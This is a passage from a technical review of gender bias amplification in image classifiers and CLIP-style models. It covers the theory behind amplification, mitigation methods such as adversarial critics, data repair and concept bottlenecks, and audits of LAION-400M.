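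Now suppose training has overestimated each weight at 0.5 and the constant is still −4. The woman's picture scores 1.5 and the man's picture 0.5, so the classifier labels both people as women. The errors of 0.1 are small, but they add up because all twenty cues point towards women. If another twenty cues pointed equally towards men and training overestimated those too, the errors would cancel.

Classifiers tend to overestimate weak cues when they have too few training examples and learn by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights after every few examples. Leino and colleagues built one artificial dataset with a strong feature for each class and 1,000 weak features, nearly all of which pointed to the same class. The classes were equally common, but the classifier predicted the favoured one 24.1 percentage points too often. In similar tests, the excess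 shrank with more training examples. Some other methods of fitting a linear classifier produced a smaller excess or almost none.

They also tested the idea on photographs. A network trained to predict CelebA's "Attractive" label applied it 7.7 percentage points too often, although almost exactly half of the pictures have that label. When they kept only the most influential features in the final layer, the excess fell to 0.2 points and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. For a network that distinguished birds from frogs, the excess fell from 1.8 to 0.4 points.

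This shows that removing weak features can help, but the proposed mechanism explains the CelebA result less well. Only 50.2% of the features pointed towards "Attractive", so the two sides were almost balanced, although features on one side may have been overestimated more than those on the other. The experiment also measured how often a network predicts a label, not how closely it ties the label to gender. Objects could well act as weak cues for gender, but Leino and colleagues did not test this.

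### Gaps in accuracy between groups

Some of the theory defines amplification differently, in terms of gaps in accuracy. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained a separate network on each of two groups, then one network on both. They define amplification as a larger accuracy gap between the groups in the joint network than in the separate networks. The groups were the same size, and in the main experiments the labels had the same proportions in each.

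Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, turned this comparison into a mathematical theory. They studied ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on the sum of its squared weights. The features first pass through a layer of fixed random weights, and the size of this layer represents the size of a network. Each group has bell-curve features, its own linear rule for the correct answer, and some random noise in its labels. The measure is

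amplification = |R₂(joint) − R₁(joint)| ÷ |R₂(separate) − R₁(separate)|

where R₁ and R₂ are the average errors on new examples from the two groups. If the separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14 and the joint model has errors of 0.09 and 0.15, the result is 0.06 ÷ 0.04 = 1.5. Any value above 1 is amplification.

The main result is a set of equations for each group's expected error when the numbers of examples, features and parameters are all very large. According to these equations, a joint model can widen the gap even if the groups are equally large and group membership is unrelated to the label. Simulations matched the equations closely.

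The theory makes several predictions about model size and regularisation, which here means the penalty on the weights:

- With more features than training examples, amplification peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of examples. Larger models still amplify the gap.
- With a strong penalty, the ratio is close to 1 for models of any size.
- With three features for every four examples, weakening the penalty generally increases amplification in models with more parameters than examples. In models with fewer parameters, it reduces the gap.

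In this theory, weakening the penalty has roughly the same effect as training longer, so amplification in large models should grow during training and then level off. Real networks don't always follow this pattern. Bell and Sagun tested a ResNet-18 on tasks made from CIFAR-100, and its ratio peaked at about 1.2 early in training, then fell to slightly above 1. Weight decay had almost no effect, and widening the network brought the ratio close to 1. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model may miss some of what happens in nonlinear networks.

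One of their predictions did hold for a real convolutional network. They coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and gave false labels to 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. The theory predicts a smaller gap for a joint model, because it can apply what it learns from the more accurately labelled red digits to the green ones.

Bell and Sagun also used real photographs from FairFace, a set of faces labelled by perceived race and age. They gave every racial group the same number of pictures and the same mix of ages. A network trained on all the groups together to estimate age was least accurate for faces labelled Black, and the accuracy gaps between these faces and all but one of the other groups were wider than when networks were trained on each group separately. For faces labelled white, the gaps to the other groups were narrower. Unequal numbers cannot explain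 these changes, but the experiment measured accuracy, not a tie between objects and a group.

### Why a penalty favours companions

A newer theory is closer to the problem of skis and skiers. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, divide each input into a core feature x, such as a boat, and a companion y, such as the blue background. They replace the boat with an unrelated object, keep the background, and measure whether the model's output still follows the original label g:

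C = Cov(f(x̃, y), g)

Here x̃ is the unrelated object, f is the model's output, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If the model's output does not depend on the background, C is zero.

For ordinary linear regression with enough data and no penalty on the weights, C is zero on average. This no longer holds when training penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose ski shapes and a skier almost always appear together. A weight of 1 on the ski shapes alone gives a sum of squares of 1. A weight of 0.5 on each cue produces the same score when both are present, but the sum of squares is only 0.5. Training with the penalty therefore tends to split the weight between the skis and the skier, and pictures of skis alone then get half the score.

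Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data, C at first rises as the penalty grows. They also proved that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where C is rising. A developer who tunes the penalty for accuracy will therefore choose a model that relies partly on the background. With a very strong penalty, C falls towards zero, but only because all of the model's outputs become small.

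They also showed that a very large model with random features behaves like a smaller linear model with a penalty, even if nobody adds one. This fits their finding that a two-layer network trained on coloured digits and on CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks still relied on the colours and backgrounds when the penalty was close to zero. But C measures reliance on a companion, and a model can rely on one without making its predictions more skewed than the data.

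## Methods for reducing gender amplification

If part of the amplification arises when a classifier has to pick one answer per picture, a developer can correct the answers without changing the trained network. Zhao and colleagues proposed this approach in 2017, in the paper that introduced the problem. They set corpus-level constraints, which limit the gender ratio across a whole set of pictures.

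### Limits on the gender ratio

The permitted range for each object is its bias score in the training labels, plus or minus 0.05. If 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the training set are men, the predicted share must lie between 65% and 75%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Predict the objects and the gender for every test picture as usual.
2. For each object, count the predicted pairs with men and with women, and check whether the ratio is in the permitted range.
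3. Where the ratio is outside the range, raise a penalty in proportion to the excess. All penalties start at zero.
4. Predict again with the penalties included in the scores, and repeat until every ratio is in range or 100 rounds have passed.

Suppose the classifier finds keyboards in 100 pictures and labels the person "man" in 83 and "woman" in 17. The upper limit is 75 men, so the excess is 8. With the published step size of 0.1, the penalty rises to 0.8. In the next round, the score for the pair "man, keyboard" falls by 0.2 (0.8 × 0.25) and the score for "woman, keyboard" rises by 0.6 (0.8 × 0.75). The label changes from "man" to "woman" in keyboard pictures where "man" was ahead by less than 0.8, and stays the same in the rest.

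On the COCO test set, mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.021, while mAP fell only from 45.40 to 45.38. The number of objects outside their permitted range fell from 38 to 16. On imSitu, amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025, but 102 of the original 149 violations remained. Men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, compared with 33% in the training data.

The penalties change the scores by the same amount in every picture. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why the method works poorly on objects that had only a small skew in training. The uniform change also means the method switches the least certain answers, which aren't necessarily the wrong ones. Adjusting a single threshold, as described earlier, reduced the same COCO score much further, to 0.001.

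The method also requires a classifier that outputs gender and new pictures with roughly the same gender ratios as the training pictures. If a ski club's archive contained equal numbers of men and women, the constraints would push the predictions away from the truth. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, also object that the calculation is computationally intensive and has to run on all the test pictures before the classifier can give its first answer. An app that labels photographs one at a time therefore couldn't use the method unless it reused penalties from an earlier batch.

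### Training against a critic

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the leakage measure, tried to remove gender information from inside the network. In their adversarial training, a second network called the critic receives the classifier's internal features and guesses the person's gender. The critic learns to reduce its own error, while the classifier's penalty is

classifier's penalty = error on objects − λ × critic's error

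where λ sets how much the critic's failure counts. Suppose λ is 0.5. One set of features gives an object error of 0.30 and a critic's error of 0.20, for a penalty of 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Another set is slightly worse for objects, at 0.32, but raises the critic's error to 0.65, close to the 0.69 that it would get by always answering fifty-fifty. The penalty is then 0.32 − 0.325, or just below zero, so training favours the second set. The critic then learns from the new features, the classifier changes them again, and so on.

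The team tested the critic at three points in a ResNet-50 that predicted COCO's objects but not gender. They compared it with hiding the people in both training and test pictures. The table gives the leakage-based measure of amplification, in percentage points.

| Method | Amplification | F1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 9.93 | 53.75 | 58.23 |
| Faces blacked out | 9.29 | 51.81 | 55.93 |
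| People blurred | 8.20 | 50.26 | 55.06 |
| People's outlines blacked out | 5.96 | 48.72 | 53.78 |
| Boxes around people blacked out | 5.29 | 41.81 | 47.42 |
| Critic on the image itself | 8.02 | 52.82 | 56.14 |
| Critic on a middle layer | 6.54 | 51.08 | 55.18 |
| Critic on the last convolutional layer | 4.57 | 52.54 | 56.35 |

Applying the critic to the last convolutional layer reduced amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 and lowered F1 by 1.21 points. Blacking out whole people reduced amplification less and lowered F1 by five points. Blacking out the boxes around them lowered F1 by almost twelve points, because the boxes also hid much of what people held and wore, which the classifier is supposed to name. The contrast was greater on imSitu, where the critic reduced amplification from 20.47 to 6.63 and F1 from 40.11 to 37.85, while boxes reduced amplification only to 10.08 and lowered F1 to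 22.75.

Damaging the features in any way tends to reduce how much gender information they leak, so Wang and colleagues also tried adding random noise to them for comparison. Only adversarial training consistently gave a better trade-off between leakage and accuracy than noise did. Blacking out people did not, even though it requires someone to outline them first.

When the critic works on the image itself, another network darkens parts of the picture before the classifier receives it, so a person can see which cues were removed. The network hides only the face in some pictures and the clothes or the whole person in others, but it often leaves objects such as a frisbee or a bench visible. Meister and colleagues later found that this method erases about a fifth of the background.

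Wang and colleagues also applied the 2017 constraints to a classifier that predicts gender and objects together. Leakage-based amplification barely changed, going from 12.85 to 13.15 points, although the same constraints can halve another measure of amplification. A likely reason is that the classifier can satisfy the constraints by switching gender labels, while leakage depends on how much its object predictions reveal about gender. With a critic, leakage-based amplification fell to 4.81 points.

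### What the critic removes along with gender

Some information is useful both for recognizing objects and for predicting gender. Correctly labeling neckties gives some information about a person's gender, because more men than women wear them. If the critic could predict gender no better than chance, the classifier would have to lose some accuracy on neckties. Wang, Qinami and colleagues make a similar point about a bank that assesses loans without using the applicant's gender. The word "nurse" in an applicant's employment history suggests a woman, but the bank needs that history to assess the loan.

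One study tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10S, in which 95% of the training pictures are in colour for five kinds of object and 95% are grey for the other five. A network trained without this method classified 88.5% of balanced test pictures correctly, while networks trained with two versions of it classified only 83.8% and 84.1% correctly. This may be partly because networks encode colour even when it is not useful as a shortcut. A simple classifier could tell colour from grey with 82% accuracy using the features of a network trained only on colour pictures. Removing that information probably damages features the network needs for recognising objects.

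The critic also did poorly on CelebA. It lowered mAP from 74.7 to 71.9 on a test weighted so that each facial attribute was equally common among men and women. Amplification on the 2017 measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019.

There is good evidence that adversarial training reduces leakage. In the 2024 study by Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, it gave a ResNet-50 the lowest leakage of any method, 3.3 on that study's scale compared with 13.4 for the untreated network. The network's mAP fell from 66.4 to 63.3. Two other types of network showed the same pattern, with a larger loss of accuracy.

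### Using the gender label instead of hiding it

Wang, Qinami and colleagues proposed the opposite approach, called domain-independent training. The network has one shared backbone but two final layers, one for pictures of women and one for pictures of men. A training picture of a woman updates the backbone and the women's layer, but not the men's layer. Since the women's layer learns only from pictures of women, gender can't help it predict which pictures contain a necktie.

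At test time, the classifier adds the two layers' scores for each label, so it doesn't need the person's gender as an input. Suppose a woman is wearing a tie. Because few women in the training images wear ties, the women's layer gives "tie" a score of −0.5, while the men's layer gives it 1.5. The total is 1.0, so the classifier reports the tie. But the men's layer was never trained on pictures of women, so this works only if ties look much the same on women and men.

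Accuracy on CIFAR-10S rose from 88.5% to 92.0%, the best result of any method in the study. On CelebA, weighted mAP rose from 74.7 to 76.3 and amplification fell from 0.010 to −0.035. The team aimed for a negative value, which means the attributes are less tied to gender in the model's predictions than in the data. Every attribute with a skew above 80% towards one gender improved. Ten of the 34 attributes did not improve, probably because each final layer has fewer examples to learn from and a small skew leaves little to gain.

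Oversampling, which repeats pictures with rare pairings, is much simpler and did even better on CelebA, with a weighted mAP of 77.6 and an amplification of −0.061. However, a network can memorise the repeated pictures. In a variant of the CIFAR test where the two groups came from different picture collections, instead of being colour and grey, oversampling lowered accuracy slightly, from 79.4% to 78.6%, because the network overfitted to a small number of repeated pictures.

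### Choosing a more even subset

Agarwal, Muku and colleagues (2021), in *Does Data Repair Lead to Fair Models?*, disagree with the conclusion that balancing a dataset is ineffective. In their view, the earlier experiments chose the wrong pictures. Their data repair method measures how unevenly objects appear alongside a chosen label, using the coefficient of variation:

c_v = standard deviation of the counts ÷ mean of the counts

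If three objects appear in 40, 50 and 60 of the selected pictures, c_v (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 8.2 ÷ 50, or 0.16. If all three appear in 50, it is zero. The method builds a subset by repeatedly adding whichever picture leaves c_v lowest. Among COCO's pictures of cups, for example, 57% also contain a person and 13% a sink. The method selected a tenth of these pictures, and each of the ten companion objects appeared in 36% of that subset.

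For gender, the team applied the method to the labels "male" and "female" and 79 co-occurring objects. If all the objects were equally common in pictures of men, and all were equally common in pictures of women, every object would have the same bias score and none would indicate gender by itself. The subset only partly achieved this, with a c_v of 0.231 for men and 0.346 for women, compared with 1.117 and 0.534 for the balanced set that Wang and colleagues used.

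A ResNet-50 trained on the new subset had a leakage-based amplification of 2.3 points, compared with 10.37 when trained on the older balanced set, with about the same F1. Three other networks improved by less. MobileNet, for example, went from 12.1 to 6.78. But the comparison doesn't give the leakage of the classifier and of the labels separately. If the labels in the new subset revealed more about gender than those in the balanced set, amplification could fall without the classifier leaking any less.

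Discarding pictures also lowers detection accuracy. In the cup experiment, an object detector trained on the half that was kept scored an mAP of 40.3, compared with 38.8 for a random half and 47.8 for the full set. Agarwal and colleagues reply that labelling often costs more than taking pictures, so a developer could select an even subset first and pay to label only that.

### Five methods on the same data

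These studies used different measures and networks, but in 2023 Zhao, Andrews and Xiang trained a ResNet-50 five times with each of the five methods, on the same selections of COCO and imSitu. Each cell gives the COCO result first, then the imSitu result. The three bias measures are multiplied by 100. The first two can be positive or negative, and zero means no average change. For imSitu, "object" means an activity or a location.

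| Method | mAP | 2017 measure | Object-to-gender | Combinations, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 53.4 / 67.1 | −0.6 / 2.5 | 2.2 / −0.3 | 14.5 / 37.5 |
| Oversampling | 51.5 / 66.3 | 1.1 / −4.5 | −3.4 / −2.4 | 14.0 / 35.8 |
| Corpus-level constraints | 50.7 / 54.7 | 3.8 / −1.4 | −6.3 / −6.2 | 14.9 / 35.4 |
| Adversarial training | 59.0 / 58.1 | −0.7 / 4.1 | 7.0 / 0.6 | 17.1 / 38.7 |
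| Domain-independent | 56.1 / 69.6 | 0.4 / 10.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 12.6 / 37.5 |
| Data repair | 48.5 / 62.3 | 0.3 / −1.8 | 1.9 / −0.1 | 17.2 / 16.2 |

The ranking of the methods depends on both the dataset and the measure. On the 2017 measure, the constraints are the furthest from zero on COCO but the closest on imSitu, while domain-independent training is almost the best on COCO and by far the worst on imSitu. On the object-to-gender measure, the constraints are the furthest from zero on imSitu.

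For COCO, the 2017 column is a weak test of any repair because the untreated classifier had almost no amplification to correct. Its score of −0.6 was already closer to zero than those of three of the five treated classifiers. The object-to-gender column is more useful, since there the untreated classifier did amplify the skew, with a score of 2.2. Data repair lowered this score slightly, to 1.9. Adversarial training more than tripled it, while oversampling and the constraints pushed it below zero and left it further from zero than before.

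In this comparison, domain-independent training made no gender prediction that objects could influence, so its zeros don't show that it reduces amplification. The method received each person's true gender label at test time and used only the final layer matching that label. The scores of exactly 0.0 were probably set by definition. Even the true labels should score slightly above or below zero, because the study compares test pictures with training labels and the two sets differ by chance.

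Choosing the layer by gender also lets gender directly affect the object predictions. The method's gender-to-object score on COCO was 0.3, the highest of the six, compared with 0.0 for no repair. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang chose this version because it had the least amplification in the original tests, but it was less accurate in those tests than the version that adds the two layers' scores (73.8 against 76.3 on CelebA).

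Data repair more than halved the score for combinations on imSitu but raised it on COCO. Rare combinations can dominate this score by chance, and removing pictures changes which combinations are rare, so neither result is easy to interpret. The team also used each method's published settings, which may not suit the new data. Adversarial training raised mAP on COCO from 53.4 to 59.0, which is hard to explain because the method lowered accuracy in every other study discussed here.

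### Nine methods and repainted people

Hirota, Andrews and colleagues compared nine older methods with their own, which trains on pictures with repainted people. Besides leakage, they measured how much the surroundings influence gender predictions. They covered the people in the test pictures, counted the "man" and "woman" answers, and divided the larger count by the smaller. The ratio was 6.3 for the untreated ResNet-50 and 1.1 for the network trained on repainted people.

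The two measures can also disagree here. Giving more weight to errors on rare groups reduced leakage from 13.4 to 8.3 but raised the ratio from 6.3 to 9.1. The ratio also favours methods that train on equal numbers of men and women. If most training pictures showed men, a network that got no useful information from a covered picture would still answer "man" more often, and those answers would count as reliance on the surroundings. Part of the fall from 6.3 to 1.1 therefore probably comes from the equal numbers rather than the repainting. Sub-sampling, which also balances the genders, gave a ratio of 2.0.

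The paper's examples show the gender-to-object errors that such a repair is meant to prevent. In one picture of a person with a surfboard, the untreated network and the one trained on oversampled data both predicted a necktie that wasn't there, while the network trained on images with repainted people did not.

Repainting can also change the objects a person is holding or standing near. Crowd workers compared 300 originals with their repainted versions and judged these objects similar in only 57% of cases, even after the team had picked the best of the generated versions. Without that selection, the figure was 9%. A repainted picture keeps its old labels, so some training pictures are presumably labelled with a handbag or a phone that has disappeared. The overall harm was small, with mAP falling by only 0.4 points, but the effect could matter for small objects that people usually hold.

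### Predicting through named concepts

A classifier's features are normally unnamed numbers. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of readable concepts, such as "a stove" or "a leash", and a single layer then predicts the activity from those scores. In theory, this hides details of the person that the task doesn't require. In March 2026, Tong and colleagues tested the idea on the imSitu selection described earlier. The language model GPT-3 supplied the concepts, and CLIP scored how well each one matched a picture. There were 1,976 concepts before a final filter.

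| Model | Accuracy (%) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP features, no concepts | 44.10 | 8.68 |
| The same with a critic | 42.83 | 7.21 |
| Concept model | 41.51 | 8.19 |
| The same with a critic | 40.06 | 6.87 |
| Concept model, top concepts only | 43.35 | 7.84 |
| The same with a critic | 42.69 | 6.29 |

The concepts alone made little difference, which Tong and colleagues attribute to information hidden in the many low scores. In one picture of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the answer, and the 307 weakest together contributed about as much as the top eight. Keeping only the 25 strongest contributions changed the answer from "frying" to "cooking". Together, hundreds of low scores for irrelevant concepts can describe the person, much as an ordinary feature list can.

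Their remedy was to keep the highest concept scores for each picture and set the rest to zero. This reduced amplification and gave better accuracy than the first concept model. Unlike most repairs, it needs no gender labels. Adding a critic brought amplification down to 6.29, 28% lower than in the model without concepts, but reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. The critic alone achieved more than half of that reduction, lowering amplification in the model without concepts from 8.68 to 7.21. The table has no error margins, so differences of a point or less may not be meaningful.

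Removing concepts suspected of bias barely reduced gender amplification. The team trained a model to predict gender from the concepts. The strongest signs of a man included "a necktie" and "a surgeon", but also "clay" and "a mat", while those of a woman included "a blouse" and "a nurse". When the team removed biased concepts and retrained, amplification did not fall, apparently because the model could still get the same information from the remaining scores. Setting 50 such concepts to zero after training lowered amplification by only 0.5 points. Balancing a dataset has the same problem, since the features left unbalanced can still carry information about gender.

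### Repairs aimed at several cues

Suppressing one shortcut can also make a network rely more on another. In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) trained a network to predict gender on COCO, treating sports and outdoor objects as one misleading cue and kitchen and indoor objects as another. In the first stage of training, they added features from a small network for each cue to the main network's features. The sum already contains the information about sports equipment, so learning it in the main network reduces the error less. In the second stage, they discarded the extra features and penalised the main network if moving its features in the direction of either cue would change its error.

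Accuracy on pictures with unusual pairings of gender and object rose from 64.6% to 83.9% for sports objects and from 67.4% to about 83% for kitchen objects. An older method, BAdd, had already reached 77.8% for sports objects and 83.1% for kitchen objects, so the clear gain over BAdd is on sports objects.

The amplification scores depend heavily on how the measure handles rare pairings. When Dwivedi and colleagues counted every pairing equally, the untreated network scored 8.55 and the repaired one 7.88, only a small improvement. After they excluded pairings with few training pictures, the scores were 8.53 and 0.73. The repair method needs labels for each cue during training, so it can't correct for cues that nobody has thought to label.

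*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) uses interactive training for gender prediction, guided by explanations of what the network relied on. It leaves out COCO pictures that show several people or in which annotators found the gender unclear. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes the pictures in which a network is most likely to guess from the surroundings.

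### Leaving gender out of the label list

Most object recognition doesn't require a gender label. Leaving it out, as Google did in 2020, eliminates object-to-gender errors, which no method discussed so far does completely. It also stops the classifier from reproducing onlookers' judgments of people's gender, a problem that better training can't correct.

Training a classifier without gender as an output needn't reduce accuracy. On COCO, Wang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 53.75 without gender and 52.52 with it. Leakage-based amplification was 9.93 points without gender and 12.85 with it. The difference in amplification was smaller on imSitu, at 20.47 points against 21.85. The missing output may not account for the whole difference, because the classifier that predicts gender also has explicit terms for pairs of labels.

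Most of the measured amplification therefore remained, and gender-to-object errors, such as predicting a tie that the surfer isn't wearing, are still possible. The near-zero gender-to-object scores on COCO are only weak evidence against such errors, because errors on uncommon objects barely affect the scores.

Removing gender from a classifier's output makes the remaining errors harder to notice. To find them, a developer still needs a test set with gender labels for the people in it, and has to compare the object predictions for men and women. The constraints can't be used on such a classifier, because they work by changing gender predictions. A critic, oversampling and separate final layers can still be used, because they need gender labels only during training. The critic result of 4.57 points came from a classifier that did not predict gender.

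Some products need gendered words, for instance to let people search for pictures of women skiing. Their classifiers could still output "person" when the picture is unclear, as Equalizer does more often than an ordinary captioner. This avoids many of the forced choices that add to amplification, but the developer must choose a confidence threshold, and a single threshold could leave more women than men without a gendered label.

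## Classifiers built on image-text training

The repairs in the previous section mostly assume a fixed list of labels and training pictures labeled with the objects and the people's gender. CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, has neither. A user can check a picture for any object by typing the object's name, and OpenAI trained the model on 400 million web pictures with accompanying text instead of labels.

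### Matching pictures with text

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Cosine similarity then scores how well the two match:

S(v, c) = (v · c) ÷ (‖v‖ × ‖c‖)

Here v is the picture's list and c is the text's. The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and ‖v‖ is the square root of v · v. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If a picture's list is (3, 4) and the list for the text "skis" is (4, 3), their similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. If the list for the text "a necktie" is (−4, 3), its similarity to the picture is zero.

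Training is contrastive. It raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption, and lowers the similarity between that picture and the captions of other pictures. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, give the penalty for SCAN, an older image-search model that learns in a similar way:

penalty = max(0, γ − S(matched pair) + S(mismatched pair))

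With a margin γ of 0.2, a matched pair scoring 0.6 and a mismatched pair scoring 0.5 give a penalty of 0.1. The penalty is zero once the matched pair scores at least 0.2 higher.

To classify a picture, the user writes labels such as "a photo of skis" and computes how similar each one is to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on that list of labels. If only one label can be right, the user picks the most similar one. If several can be right, each label needs its own similarity cut-off.

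Contrastive training does no more than ordinary training to make a model separate skis from skiers. Any feature that distinguishes a ski picture from the others in its batch lowers the penalty, whether it responds to the skis, the snow or the padded jacket. Captions also provide less information than labels about which objects are absent. A COCO picture without skis has an explicit zero for "skis", but a web caption that doesn't mention skis is no evidence that the picture has none.

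### Labelling 200 million people

OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so researchers study LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size on which others have trained their own versions of CLIP. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* is an audit of the whole collection, or at least of the 376 million pairs whose pictures were still online when the team downloaded them in September 2022. The annotation was automatic:

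1. An object detector drew 277 million boxes around people. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 200 million boxes in 108 million pictures.
2. Three multimodal models, which take both pictures and text as input, labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear.
3. The team kept 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all of them cases where the three models agreed, and used most of them to train a smaller classifier.
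4. That classifier labelled all 200 million boxes. A second classifier, built in much the same way, assigned one of seven categories of perceived race or ethnicity, or "unclear".

The gender classifier labeled 97.2% of the test boxes correctly, but these were mostly easy cases on which three models had already agreed. On two datasets with human labels, it scored 95% and 90%. Two people also checked 648 pictures and found no case where it had confused a man with a woman. But when a person was mostly hidden and the checkers had chosen "unclear", the classifier sometimes assigned a gender anyway, apparently from clothing. The audit is supposed to measure this kind of guessing from context. If the classifier tends to label hidden figures in hard hats as men, it makes the link between men and building sites look stronger than it is.

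Besides the surplus of men, the audit found that only 17% of the pictures show both men and women. Most captions of people are therefore paired with a single gender, so a model can easily tie the words to that gender. In more than half of the boxes, the person's race or ethnicity is unclear. About 28% are labelled white, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group.

The team then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Men appeared with these words 57% more often than expected from their share of the collection. People labelled Black appeared with them 51% more often than expected and people labelled Middle Eastern 206% more often, while people labelled white or East Asian appeared 22% less often. The counts don't separate suspects from police officers, victims or actors in a crime series, but neither does contrastive training, so a model could learn the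 link from any of these pictures.

### How closely the models follow the data

To compare the data with the models, the team took 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", each of which appears in at least 100 captions. For each word they found the captions that contain it, kept the pictures showing only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. They then measured the lean of a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M:

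lean = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of all the similarities

A straight line through the 2,261 points explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's lean, depending on which pictures represented men and women. The figure was highest for pictures from LAION-400M. The team also tested two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "a picture of a sailor" and counting the women in 100 pictures per word. A straight line explained 64% of the variation for one version and 63% for the other. The audit summarises the share explained across these tests as 60–70% of gender bias.

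That figure describes how well the data predicts which words are more skewed than others. It doesn't show whether the model exaggerates those skews, so the audit doesn't measure amplification. Suppose women make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the people pictured with three words in the data, and 10%, 50% and 90% in a generator's images. Each word's distance from 50% has doubled, yet a straight line still explains 100% of the variation.

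This is still the best evidence that co-occurrence matters in models of this size, because the link holds across thousands of words and the team found the same trends in 12 versions of CLIP. It remains a correlation, since nobody retrained a model on altered captions. Another limitation is that the Stable Diffusion models learned from a larger collection by the same organisation, which the team assumed to be similar. Curved lines explained only one to three points more than straight ones. What remains unexplained may come from indirect links, where a word becomes tied to men because it often appears with other words that are. The words also describe people, so it is unknown how well the counts would predict CLIP's treatment of objects such as forks and keyboards.

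### Recognising objects next to men and women

Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, tested objects using CLIP and two models built on it: Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which labels every pixel. The pictures came from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 photographs with detailed object labels. The researchers kept pictures with a single perceived gender and objects that appear at least 50 times with each gender, which left 25,215 pictures and 408 objects. About twice as many pictures showed men as women.

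For each object, they calculated average precision (AP) separately for pictures of men and pictures of women. Many objects had a clear gap, often in the same direction for all three models. Neckties, for example, scored higher with men. These gaps cancelled out in the average over all objects. They repeated the test on 1,412 COCO pictures and looked for objects with a gap of more than five points in the same direction in both datasets. They found 20 for CLIP and 15 for Detic.

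These gaps could appear even if the models recognise objects equally well in pictures of women and men. As with skis, AP is lower when an object is rarer, so such a model would still score lower on neckties for women if fewer women wear them. The agreement between the two datasets doesn't rule this out, because neckties are probably rarer with women in both.

Hall and colleagues found that Visual Genome's annotators had used "necktie" for halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, so a model that looks for ordinary ties will miss more of the labelled "neckties" on women. They also found that the gaps between women and men tended to match the associations in word2vec, an older model that learned word meanings from news text. They suggest that bias in language carries over to vision models. The match could also arise because news reports and photographs both reflect who wears ties.

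### Searching for "a person"

CLIP can also search a collection, by ranking all its pictures by their similarity to a query. Wang, Liu and Wang rewrote COCO captions to remove gender, so that "a little girl" became "a little child", and used them as queries. Among the top ten results, they counted the pictures showing only men and only women:

bias = (men − women) ÷ (men + women)

CLIP's gender bias score averaged 0.265 on a test set of 1,000 pictures. The paper equates this to about 6.4 men for every 3.6 women, though the formula gives 6.3 and 3.7. SCAN, which was trained on COCO, had a similar score of 0.251. On Flickr30K, another set of photographs, men made up nearly seven in ten of each model's results, and for "a person is cooking", two of CLIP's top ten pictures showed women.

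The measure scores results against an equal split of men and women, which is a reasonable aim for a search engine but a poor test of the model. COCO contains more men than women, so a search that picked people at random would return roughly seven men in ten. An exact comparison with random selection is impossible because queries that return neither men nor women count as zero, which lowers the average. CLIP's result on COCO is therefore not evidence that CLIP adds to the surplus of men.

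The same study contains a better test, based on Google Images results for 100 occupations. For each occupation, the researchers compared the average similarity CLIP gave pictures of men with the average it gave pictures of women, which doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The average difference was 0.0111. They then deleted 100 of the roughly 500 numbers in CLIP's lists, choosing those that carried the most information about gender, and the difference fell to 0.0064. On COCO, the deletion lowered the search bias from 0.265 to 0.206. The share of queries with the right picture in the top ten dropped from 88% to 86%.

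Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, used equal numbers of men and women to remove the problem of a male majority, and changed only the surroundings. They searched with prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" and measured how far the top 1,000 results were from an even split. For the smallest of three original CLIP models, blacking out a random tenth of the objects changed this skew by an average of 16.6% across four datasets. On COCO, the same change shifted the skew by 11.6%, while slightly blurring the background shifted it by 14.3% and slightly changing the brightness shifted it by only 0.5%. Part of what looks like a reaction to the person's gender is thus a reaction to the objects and background. The study reports the size of each shift but not its direction, so it doesn't show whether the surroundings were making the skew larger or smaller.

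### Objects that aren't in the picture

Multimodal models that describe pictures or answer questions about them combine a large language model with an image network, often CLIP's. Like the older captioners, they can continue a familiar phrase regardless of the picture. After "a table set with plates, forks and", the word "knives" is likely even if the picture shows none. Training examples can strengthen this tendency. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested five such models at a time when most of the examples used to teach this kind of model to follow instructions came from COCO, where certain objects often appear together.

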